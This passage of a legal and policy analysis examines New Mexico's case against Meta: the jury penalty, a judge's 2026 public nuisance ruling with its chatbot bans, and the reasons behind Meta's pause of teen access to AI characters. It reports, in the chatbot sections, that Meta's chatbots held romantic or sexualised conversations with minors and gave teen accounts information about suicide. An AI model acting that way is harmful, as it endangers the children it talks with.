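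The compromise looks reasonable against the figures the jurors had. It comes to 18% of the state's 208,700 users, not far below the state's own estimate that 21% had experienced harm. Prokop (2026), in *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*, put it at a quarter of the state's teenagers. That would mean New Mexico has only about 150,000 teenagers, so a jury that accepted the state's higher figure might have penalised Meta for more teenagers than live there. Second accounts, visitors from other states and children under 13 could explain part of the difference.

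On 26 March, two days after the verdict, the court issued an order correcting the verdict form. Biedscheid later cited the order for the total of 75,000 violations but did not explain what had been wrong with the form. Reporters had already given the amount as $375 million on the day of the verdict, so the correction did not change it. Most likely, the form had recorded the violations on the two claims in a confusing way, perhaps by showing 37,500 where the total should have been.

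Meta said it would appeal. How violations were counted is an obvious target, because it affects the size of the penalty more than the jurors' findings about Meta's honesty do. If a higher court accepted one penalty per misleading statement, Meta could remain liable on both claims and owe less than $1 million.

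## The judge's August 2026 ruling and its order on chatbots

Biedscheid opened Phase 2, the public nuisance trial, six weeks after the jury's verdict. Four days earlier, on 30 April, Torrez had asked for sweeping changes to how Meta runs its platforms for children. Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune that Meta had threatened to pull Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp out of New Mexico. The company objected to a demand that it verify with 99% accuracy that young users were at least 13. In a filing described in the Washington Examiner's *Meta threatens to shut down apps in New Mexico* (2026), it argued that it would have to shut down "for all users in the state" or accept "impossible obligations".

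The lawyers filed written closing arguments in mid-June, and Biedscheid ruled on 6 August. He ruled for the state on public nuisance but ordered only some of the changes it wanted. Four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs deal with chatbots.

### The factory and its pollution

Meta's lawyers had brought up the polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. Biedscheid's judgment for the New Mexico First Judicial District Court treats Meta's platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements on them as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation that children suffer as the pollution. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, slightly misstates the comparison by describing Meta's "operational model" as the toxic emission. In Biedscheid's version, Meta can keep the factory open and make the same products, but it has to deal with the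 harm.

Biedscheid concluded that harms such as teenage depression had injured the public as well as individual teenagers, because their effects had spread into public institutions. School staff described competing with Instagram for pupils' attention. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, testified that children in crisis slept in emergency room hallways while they waited for psychiatric beds. Police needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports of child exploitation in New Mexico, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them before sending them.

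The police example is the strongest, since the extra work follows directly from how Meta handles its reports. Meta's share of the strain on hospitals is harder to establish. Zachary Ward, the scientist who had given the jury Meta's user numbers, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media, and that these children made up 21% of all those with such a concern. By those estimates, nearly half of the age group has at least one concern, so Ward must have defined the term broadly. The problems he measured included sleeping less than eight hours.

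A single survey also can't show whether social media made pupils unhappy or whether unhappy pupils used it more, although Ward adjusted for other factors and drew on published research. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole.

Ward's estimates covered all social media, not just Meta's platforms. A witness for the state acknowledged that criminals who commit sextortion mainly use Snapchat. In 2024, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, compared with 50% for Instagram. Biedscheid accepted that other companies shared the blame but held that Meta was liable as long as it was a substantial cause. He followed a California ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint. He also treated the 75,000 violations the jury found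 as evidence that Meta had behaved unreasonably, so the jury's verdict on Meta's honesty helped the state win on public nuisance as well.

### The $567 million fund

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund. He set aside $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and assessment, and $33 million for awareness and prevention. The remaining $24 million would pay for referrals and for running and evaluating the programmes.

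The state had based its request on a 15-year plan by Dana Weiner, a child welfare expert. Biedscheid cut the period to five years, reasoning that a longer plan would treat harms that do not exist yet. He reduced the sum again because other companies had contributed to the problem, though he did not state the percentage. He also refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics.

With the jury's $375 million, Meta owes $942 million in all. Only the jury's part is a penalty, although the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta* calls the whole amount "total penalties" and *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* (Moon, 2026) describes the fund as a fine. How the fund is classified could matter on appeal, because federal courts have read New Mexico's nuisance statute as allowing abatement but not damages. Biedscheid relied on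 decisions from elsewhere, having found no earlier New Mexico case in which a court had created such a fund. If a higher court decides the fund is compensation, Meta has a good chance of overturning at least some of it.

Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026), so the $942 million total is less than six days' profit. The $25 billion judgment of October 2026 came from a separate New Mexico case over Facebook users' privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026; Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026).

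### What he granted and what he refused

Meta had proposed or already adopted many of the measures Biedscheid ordered. Meta must keep its Teen Accounts in New Mexico, and it may not recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger or let the stranger message the minor. It must hide "like" counts from under-18s by default and stop most notifications to them overnight and during school hours. Under-18s may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. Meta must also show teenagers a weekly banner with links to safety information and report to the court on its compliance twice a year.

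Biedscheid largely sided with Meta on age checks. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 federal law, restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. He concluded that it prevented him from ordering Meta to ask children for such data, even to check their age. He adopted Meta's proposals instead, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must keep improving its age prediction and try, within two years, to build a model that identifies children under 13.

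The judge did not restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, although he found that they made the apps very hard for many teenagers to put down. Meta's competitors use them too, and he thought that restricting only Meta could damage its business unfairly. He was also concerned that such an order would conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, because these features affect how users see other people's posts. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press she was disappointed that he left these features unrestricted. She supported the measures on "like" counts and adult strangers.

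Biedscheid refused to regulate Meta's algorithms for much the same legal reasons, and he found the state's proposals "vague and aspirational". He wrote that he was granting no relief on algorithms, but the ban on recommending minors to adult strangers does restrict what the recommendation software can do. The ban also addresses the danger at the centre of Torrez's complaint.

The state also asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid thought the request would let the monitor choose which harms to measure, set the acceptable level of each, and tell Meta what to make. He denied the request, leaving the state to return to court if Meta broke the order.

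### The chatbot evidence

Biedscheid made one factual finding about chatbots, in paragraph 33 of the judgment, which is in a part about how Meta's features encourage harmful contact between adults and children. He found that the harm "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". He cited the May testimony of Brian Levine, the expert on online child exploitation, about such misuse and its dangers for users under 18. That testimony fills about eight pages of a transcript of more than 21,000 pages.

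That is evidence of what the chatbots could do, but not of how often they did it. Biedscheid gave no estimate of how many New Mexico teenagers had had such conversations and identified no child whom a chatbot had harmed. He did have another expert's estimate that sexual abuse involving technology in general affected 70,784 children in the state in 2023.

Biedscheid gave his reasons in paragraphs 157 and 158. In both phases, Meta had spent considerable time showing that adolescents often tried to get around its age checks and other safety tools. This helped its defence, since a company can hardly stop every determined teenager. But with chatbots, he wrote, Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as intended. He thought Meta should have expected adolescents and others to misuse chatbots, out of malice or mischief, in ways that hurt themselves or other people.

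He cited no testimony for Meta's surprise, so it is unclear which witness or lawyer he meant. Meta had its own red team trying to misuse its chatbots, so the company plainly expected some people to try. That weakens an argument Meta could make, that expecting users to lie about their birthdays does not mean expecting them to coax a chatbot into a sexual scene.

Meta may have a better argument on the standard of proof. Earlier in the judgment, Biedscheid limited himself to harms that were already happening and risks that were "highly probable". He described chatbot misuse as foreseeable and "reasonably expected", which is probably a lower standard. An appeal court might decide that Levine's testimony was enough, or want evidence that such conversations were common in New Mexico.

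### The two prohibitions

In paragraph 159, Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" two kinds of conversation:

- users under 18 in New Mexico may not have romantic or sexualised interactions with Meta's chatbots;
- adults in New Mexico may not use a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualised or romantic interaction with anyone under 18.

The order's ban for under-18s covers romance as well as sex, so it is the part most clearly aimed at something Meta's written standards once permitted. The ban for adults covers the conversations that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to in 2024, including those with user-made characters presented as children.

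Because the order uses the word "prevent", Meta could have a sound written rule and still violate the order if a chatbot didn't follow it. On a literal reading, every lapse like those in The Wall Street Journal's tests would now be a violation if it involved a New Mexico teenager. Biedscheid set no acceptable failure rate and required no particular test, though elsewhere he required Meta to improve its detection of new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the five years.

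The chatbot order will be harder for the state to enforce than, for example, the limits on notifications, because it sets no rate or test. An investigator can check whether a phone receives notifications at midnight, but conversations with a chatbot are private. Meta's twice-yearly reports must cover every measure, but the company will be reporting on itself. The state's investigators could pose as teenagers again, as they did with Issa Bee in 2023.

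Taken literally, the word "discuss" in the ban for adults would stop a mother from asking the assistant for advice about her 16-year-old's first boyfriend, or a woman from talking about abuse she suffered as a child. Biedscheid surely did not intend that, and a court would probably read the order more narrowly. But Meta might block whole subjects rather than risk a violation, leaving people with good reasons to ask without an answer.

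The order also does not cover suicide or self-harm, even though Biedscheid had written that users would harm themselves by misusing chatbots. On those subjects, New Mexico teenagers still depend on Meta's own rules.

### Why he treated chatbots differently from algorithms

The First Amendment and Section 230 had both stopped Biedscheid from regulating algorithms, but he raised neither in the chatbot passage and did not explain why he treated chatbots differently.

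The explanation for Section 230 is fairly obvious, since Meta's own software writes the chatbots' replies. In the factory comparison, users supply the posts, while the factory itself produces a chatbot's sexual reply to a 14-year-old.

The First Amendment objection is harder to dismiss. Biedscheid had avoided orders that would change what people see on Facebook and Instagram, but he banned chatbot conversations because of their subject. American courts generally let states keep sexual material from minors, so the ban on sexualised chats with under-18s looks fairly safe. The ban on romantic chats is less certain to survive, because a romantic conversation need not be sexual. The ban for adults may be the most open to challenge, since fictional text gets more protection than images of real children and the word "discuss" is so broad.

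Meta may not want that argument, because it says it already forbids romantic and sexual conversations with teenagers and would have to explain in public why a court should not hold it to its own rule.

### The order and the pause compared

By August, Meta had already cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters. The pause and the order overlap less than one might expect:

| | The pause | The court order |
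|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users with a teen birthday and users Meta suspects of being teens | Users under 18, and adults whose chats involve sex or romance with a minor |
| Where | Worldwide, in all of Meta's apps | New Mexico, on Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp |
| Which chatbots | AI characters only | Meta's AI chatbots, including the Meta AI assistant |
| What it bars | All conversations with AI characters | For under-18s, romantic or sexualised interactions; for adults, simulating or discussing such interactions with a minor |
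| How long | Until Meta has a new version ready, with no date given | Five years, not counting time spent on appeal if Meta posts a bond |
| Who can end it | Meta | The state, by written agreement, or a court |

The rule about who can end the order's protections early appears in the part of the judgment on child sexual exploitation, before the chatbot passage. Its wording, "any minimum standards of protection", seems broad enough to cover chatbots.

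The order changes little at first for a 15-year-old in Albuquerque who gave Meta her real birthday. She had already lost access to the AI characters, and Meta's rules already barred the assistant from romance with teenagers. The main difference is that Meta can no longer relax that rule for her at will. If Meta brought the characters back, the order would let her talk to them about homework or football. The order does not protect a 15-year-old in Texas, who still relies on the pause.

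The order may give more protection to a boy who has told Instagram he is 22. Biedscheid applied the limits on notifications to "known or estimated" accounts of minors, but he left those words out of the chatbot ban. Read strictly, the ban makes Meta responsible for the boy's chatbot conversations even if it has never detected his age. That would be harsh, given how much of the judgment is about the difficulty of knowing users' ages, and Biedscheid might not enforce it that way. If Meta believes someone is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, the order requires it to treat the person as a minor until they prove otherwise.

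The oddest gap in the order is WhatsApp, which Biedscheid excluded because it does not recommend strangers or posts to teenagers and because he thought the privacy benefits of its encryption outweighed the risks. Those reasons make sense in a case about predators but have little to do with chatbots. A teenager can start a conversation with the assistant on WhatsApp without any recommendation, and a romantic reply is no safer there than on Instagram. Biedscheid did not discuss this, and he may not have had chatbots in mind when he excluded the app. He also did not make clear whether the order covers Messenger or the separate Meta AI app.

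### Meta's response and the appeal

Meta disagreed with the ruling and intended to appeal, according to Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). In a statement that did not mention chatbots, the company said it was "confident in our record of protecting teens online" and had been open about how hard it is to find and remove bad actors.

The state hardly mentioned chatbots either. News From The States (2026) reported that Torrez called the judgment "historic" and complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children online. His department, the New Mexico Department of Justice, did not include the chatbot order in the list of reforms in its announcement or in the list of ten it gave state legislators.

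That changed on 26 August, the day Meta announced its settlement with 52 other attorneys general, when a legislator asked whether New Mexico would have been better off joining them. Lauren Rodriguez, a spokeswoman for Torrez's department, replied that New Mexico had won stronger terms, including "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", according to Searchlight New Mexico. Steven Perfrement, a lawyer for the department, said New Mexico's teenagers would probably get the settlement's protections anyway, because Meta would find it difficult to run its apps differently in one state. If he is right, Meta may also find it easier to apply New Mexico's chatbot rules everywhere. But Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told the Associated Press that Meta could identify New Mexico users reasonably well from their internet addresses.

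Meta had not filed its appeal by 26 August, Searchlight New Mexico reported, and the usual 30-day deadline would fall in early September. The week before, its lawyers had asked Biedscheid to let it post a $1.8 billion bond so that the state could not collect the $942 million that Meta owes while the appeal was pending. New Mexico Statutes' *Supersedeas and stay in civil actions* (2016) requires a bond of double the judgment, which is close to the amount Meta proposed. It is unclear whether Biedscheid approved the request.

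The order's five years began on 6 August, but if Meta posts a bond, the clock stops during an appeal and resumes if Meta loses. Biedscheid did not say whether Meta must obey the chatbot bans while the clock is stopped. Huamani and Schuettler reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the new measures. Meta's first compliance report is due on 31 December 2026, unless the appeal has delayed it.

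## Why then? The explanations for the pause's timing, tested against the record

Meta does not appear to have said why it announced the pause on 23 January rather than in December or March. It cited feedback from parents and a rebuild of the characters, reasons that would have fitted almost any date that winter. Outside observers tried to explain the timing, mostly by pointing to a trial date.

### What observers said

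Most journalists only noted the coincidence. Oreskovic wrote that the pause came "just days before" the New Mexico trial. MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions* and TechCrunch also mentioned that trial. None of the three wrote that Meta had acted because of it. Engadget listed the trial alongside investigations of Meta by the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, carrying an Associated Press report, instead noted that Meta, TikTok and YouTube were due in court in Los Angeles the following week.

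Two trials were about to start when Meta paused the characters, so reporters could have linked the pause to either one. The Los Angeles case is the weaker explanation. Chatbots were not officially part of it, so Meta had little to gain there by withdrawing them.

A few people asserted a motive. The youth-research firm YPulse wrote in *Meta is suspending teen's access to AI characters* (2026) that the timing "isn't coincidental" because Meta faced trial in New Mexico the next week. It described the trial as being about social media addiction, which was only part of the case. The trial date gave Meta a possible reason to act, but it doesn't establish that Meta acted for that reason.

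Mashable called the announcement a "Friday news dump", meaning that Meta had released embarrassing news when the press was least likely to cover it. The article, reposted as *Meta hits pause on its AI characters for teens*, also called the pause "clearly an admission" that something could go very wrong with the characters. The choice of a Friday is poor evidence that Meta was trying to bury the news, because Meta had also promised its parental controls on a Friday (Fortune, 2025), and it presumably wanted parents to hear about those.

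Raúl Torrez had an obvious interest in claiming credit for the pause, but he does not seem to have commented on it. The main child-safety groups apparently offered no view on its timing.

### The day count

| Event | Date | Distance from the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Meta promises parental controls | 17 October 2025 | 98 days before |
| New Mexico wins access to chatbot records | 7 November 2025 | 77 days before |
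| Judge Biedscheid rejects Meta's last attempts to avoid trial | 12 January 2026 | 11 days before |
| Wired reports Meta's request to exclude chatbots | 22 January 2026 | 1 day before |
| Employees' messages about chatbots become public | 26 January 2026 | 3 days after |
| Phase 1 opens | 2 February 2026 | 10 days after |
| Opening statements | 9 February 2026 | 17 days after |

News about the case was so frequent by then that almost any announcement about chatbots would have come close to some of it, so the short gaps are weak evidence of a connection. Meta's October promise came a week after its lawyers had opposed handing over the chatbot records, and a suspicious reader could have seen a connection there too.

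If Meta had to say something about the promised controls between January and March 2026 and picked the day at random, it would have had about a one in nine chance of landing in the ten days before the Santa Fe trial. The chance of landing close to some awkward event, including the Los Angeles trial or the release of the messages, would have been higher. The timing is therefore a reason to ask whether the trial prompted the pause, but it is weak evidence by itself.

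The pause came 77 days after the November ruling, an oddly long wait if the ruling had frightened Meta into cutting off teenagers. Meta's lawyers may have needed that time to find and read the records, in which case the company's worry would have grown slowly. This is a guess, since nobody outside Meta knows when its executives learned what the records contained.

### Meta's account of a product between versions

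If Meta's own explanation is right, the announcement should have come around the time the controls were due, and a new version for teenagers should have followed. The timing fits well, because Meta had told parents to expect the controls early in 2026 and by late January had to deliver them soon or explain the delay.

Meta had also withdrawn characters twice before when no child-safety trial was close, so it could have paused them in January 2026 without one. It removed its celebrity personas in 2024, and in January 2025 it took down its own AI character profiles after a backlash over perceived racism, as Mashable recalled.

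Later events fit less well with the idea that the pause was a short gap between two versions. More than eight months later, teenagers still had no new version, although Meta had launched topic insights for the assistant in April. The delay is only weak evidence of what Meta intended in January, because plans for AI products change quickly and the company may have expected to finish by spring.

Not wanting to build the controls twice also explains delaying the controls better than it explains suspending teenagers' access to the characters. Something else must have made it unattractive to keep offering teenagers the characters without an off switch, and Meta was under plenty of outside pressure that could have done so.

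### Pressure from outside New Mexico

Regulators and state officials had been pressing Meta about its chatbots since the summer. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti led the August letter from 44 attorneys general to Meta and other AI companies (Tennessee Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, 2025). Torrez had not joined the May letter to Meta, but the list of state attorneys general shows that he signed this one. The New Mexico case and the wider campaign were therefore not entirely separate pressures.

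The Washington Post then reported that Meta's chatbots had given teen accounts information about suicide. MediaPost wrote that Meta acknowledged it had let the bots discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and romance with teenagers, and said it would train them to avoid those subjects. On this reading, the pause was the third step in five months, after the retraining and the October promise.

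Other companies were moving the same way. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced in the autumn that it would bar under-18s from its chats. In January 2026 it and Google settled lawsuits brought by parents of children who had died by suicide. OpenAI said in the week of the pause that it was introducing new age-verification technology for ChatGPT. Once Character.AI had shut minors out, Meta was one of the best-known companies still offering them chatbots with personalities, which made it a likely target for further lawsuits.

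Legislation explains the timing less well. California's new law required chatbot operators to have procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also required chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they were not talking to a human and should take a break, Axios reported. Meta could have complied without pausing the characters. A US Senate bill would have banned AI companions for minors, which is close to what Meta did, but it had not become law, and Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios that strong federal legislation was unlikely. Meta may have hoped that acting voluntarily would make a ban look unnecessary, but there is no evidence of this.

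Wider pressure explains well why Meta withdrew this kind of product and why it did so worldwide. A New Mexico jury had no particular reason to care whether teenagers in France could chat with an AI character. But a single worldwide policy is also simpler to run, so the pause's scope does not rule out the New Mexico trial as a motive.

If Meta was trying to satisfy attorneys general with the pause, it left some of their main complaints unaddressed. The letter the South Carolina Attorney General published in May concerned the assistant, and it included the charge that adults could practise grooming on an AI posing as a child. After the pause, teenagers could still use the assistant and adults could still use the characters.

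None of this explains the late January timing either. The letters and the federal inquiry were months old, and none of them seems to have set a deadline for that week. The settlements and OpenAI's announcement were recent, but neither bound Meta.

### Getting ahead of the documents

The messages that New Mexico made public on 26 January included an account of Zuckerberg rejecting an off switch for parents. If Meta expected this to reach the news, it would have wanted to be able to say that teenagers no longer had access to its AI characters. Its representative did cite the pause to Engadget when the messages came out.

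Meta could probably foresee the release, at least roughly, because it had reason to expect a reply to its request to exclude chatbots. This is an inference, and no evidence has emerged that Meta knew the date.

There are reasons to doubt that Meta timed the pause to soften the impact of the messages. The records were Meta's own, and it had handed them over at least weeks earlier, so it could have acted sooner. The pause also did little to reduce coverage, and it gave reporters a second reason to write about chatbots and children that week. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters* put the pause and the filing in a single headline, from which a reader could easily conclude that Meta was reacting to the documents, although the pause came first. The continued coverage doesn't rule out the motive, since the plan may simply have worked badly.

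The filing came three days after the pause, sooner than any of the other later events considered here. But it can explain the pause's timing only if Meta expected the filing, and the record has no evidence that it did.

### Preparing for the trial

If this explanation is right, Meta should have acted once a trial looked certain, in a form its lawyers could use, and they should then have used it. The date fits. Meta announced the pause eleven days after Biedscheid cleared the way for trial, and at almost exactly the time its lawyers were trying to exclude chatbots from the trial. Someone at Meta very likely connected the pause with the case.

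The form of the pause fits badly with a trial strategy. Teenagers would lose access only "in the coming weeks", so Meta could not be sure it could tell jurors on the first day that the characters were gone. The pause also let teenagers keep using Meta's assistant, which had done badly in The Wall Street Journal's tests. And a lawyer who wants jurors to hear nothing about chatbots would not normally put them in the news ten days before jury selection.

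Still, Meta's lawyers may have thought the publicity was worth it if the pause helped the company in court. The pause could help more in one phase of the trial than in the other.

### What Meta could gain in Phase 1

Pausing AI characters for teens could have done very little for Meta's defence under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act (UPA). Any penalties would be for misleading people in the past, so withdrawing one feature in January 2026 could not reduce the number of violations. The pause might have made jurors think better of Meta when they considered whether it had acted wilfully, but to get that benefit Meta would have had to raise the subject of chatbots, which it had asked the judge to exclude.

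The pause was also unlikely to do Meta much harm there. Rule 11-407 of the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rules of Evidence* bars lawyers from using a safety measure that a defendant took after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule covers only measures that would have made the earlier harm less likely. If a shop puts a handrail on its stairs after a customer falls, the customer's lawyer cannot cite the handrail as proof that the stairs were dangerous. Without such a rule, a company facing trial would have a reason to leave the danger in place until the verdict.

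Mashable read the pause as an admission, which is the kind of argument the rule keeps from a jury. New Mexico's lawyers would have struggled to argue to jurors that Meta withdrew the characters because it knew they were harming children.

The rule has exceptions. A judge may admit the later measure to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If a Meta executive had testified that the company could not keep teenagers away from its characters, the state could have offered the pause as evidence to the contrary.

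The case notes in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rule 11-407* show that the state's courts read the first exception narrowly. In a 1995 case, a jockey sued a racetrack after his horse veered and he struck a post and the rail. A defence witness testified that he had not thought the track was dangerous. The appeals court held that this testimony did not entitle the jockey to introduce evidence of safety measures the track took later. By the same reasoning, a Meta witness could have defended the company's conduct as reasonable without making the pause admissible as evidence.

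Another case was more useful to the state. A locomotive engineer was hurt setting a handbrake after his employer, the railway BNSF, had developed a trailer for teaching handbrake safety. The court held in 2015 that the trailer was not a later measure. It added that the rule protects a defendant who first learns of the danger from the accident, and that one who already knew of the problem and had proposed a remedy does not deserve the same protection.

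Meta's staff had asked for an off switch in 2024, and the company had promised one in October 2025, so the state could have argued that Meta was in the railway's position. That argument is stronger for the 2024 request and the 2025 promise than for the pause, because the railway had built its trailer before the engineer was hurt, while Meta announced the pause after most of the conduct on trial.

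(A federal court held in 2002 that the rule does not apply to product liability cases. The holding is probably out of date, because the New Mexico Supreme Court rewrote the rule in 2012 to cover product defects expressly, and New Mexico was not suing Meta for product liability anyway.)

### What Meta could gain in Phase 2

The public nuisance claim gave Meta a better reason to change its products before trial. According to a legal treatise that Biedscheid quoted, an injunction "applies only to the future", and he considered remedies only for harm that was continuing or highly probable. If teenagers could no longer access the characters by May, Meta could argue that this part of the problem had ended and needed no court order. Rule 11-407 probably would not have excluded evidence of the pause for this purpose, because the evidence would be used to decide what still needed fixing rather than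 to prove fault.

Meta did argue this way about its platforms generally. Swift (2026) reported for MLex that Meta's first Phase 2 witness, Instagram's data science director, said the platform already had key protections the state wanted. The state was then seeking a $3.7 billion abatement fund and design changes, so Meta had much to gain by persuading the judge that less remained to be done.

Meta got a milder order with this argument but did not avoid one. In the judgment of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, Biedscheid credited Meta with "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit and barred it from weakening them. Instagram had already stopped offering end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading users' messages. He ordered Meta not to bring it back during the order's five-year term.

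This was a decent result for Meta, because an order to keep doing what it already does is far less burdensome than the state's full list. A lawyer could therefore sensibly have recommended voluntary changes before trial, even while expecting to lose. But nobody at Meta could have known in January how Biedscheid would respond.

He treated the chatbots differently. He wrote two prohibitions without mentioning the pause or ordering Meta to continue it. The pause was a poor basis for arguing that the danger had passed, because Meta could lift it at any time.

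A voluntary measure lacks an outside check. Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative, an advocacy group, welcomed Biedscheid's reforms in August because someone "in an official capacity" would now be "checking the homework of these companies", PBS reported. She was speaking about the whole order, but nobody had that job while the pause was Meta's only commitment on AI characters.

### Did anyone use the pause in court?

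The pause apparently did not come up at trial in any way that mattered. No press account seems to describe either side raising it before the jury, though a witness may have mentioned it somewhere in the very long transcript.

Biedscheid's account of Meta's position on chatbots is the best clue. He did not record an argument that teenagers had lost access to the characters, which Meta would naturally have made if it had paused them with the trial in mind. Perhaps Meta's lawyers did make the argument and he thought it too weak to mention. But if Meta had designed the pause to help its case, his account would probably say more about it.

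### Evidence of motive

No direct evidence of why Meta chose that date, such as an email, testimony or a former employee's account, appears to have become public. The New Mexico case may never produce any, because the gathering of documents and testimony ended in December 2025, before the announcement. Advice from Meta's lawyers about timing would normally be privileged. Another lawsuit or the federal inquiry could still reveal the internal discussion.

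Until then, any answer is an inference. The most plausible is that Meta had reason to withdraw the characters even without New Mexico's lawsuit, because it had not finished the controls and its competitors were already restricting minors. The trial probably made it less willing to wait until March. The evidence that the trial had this effect is a ten-day gap and a legal incentive that mattered mainly for Phase 2, and a single internal email about the launch schedule could show otherwise.
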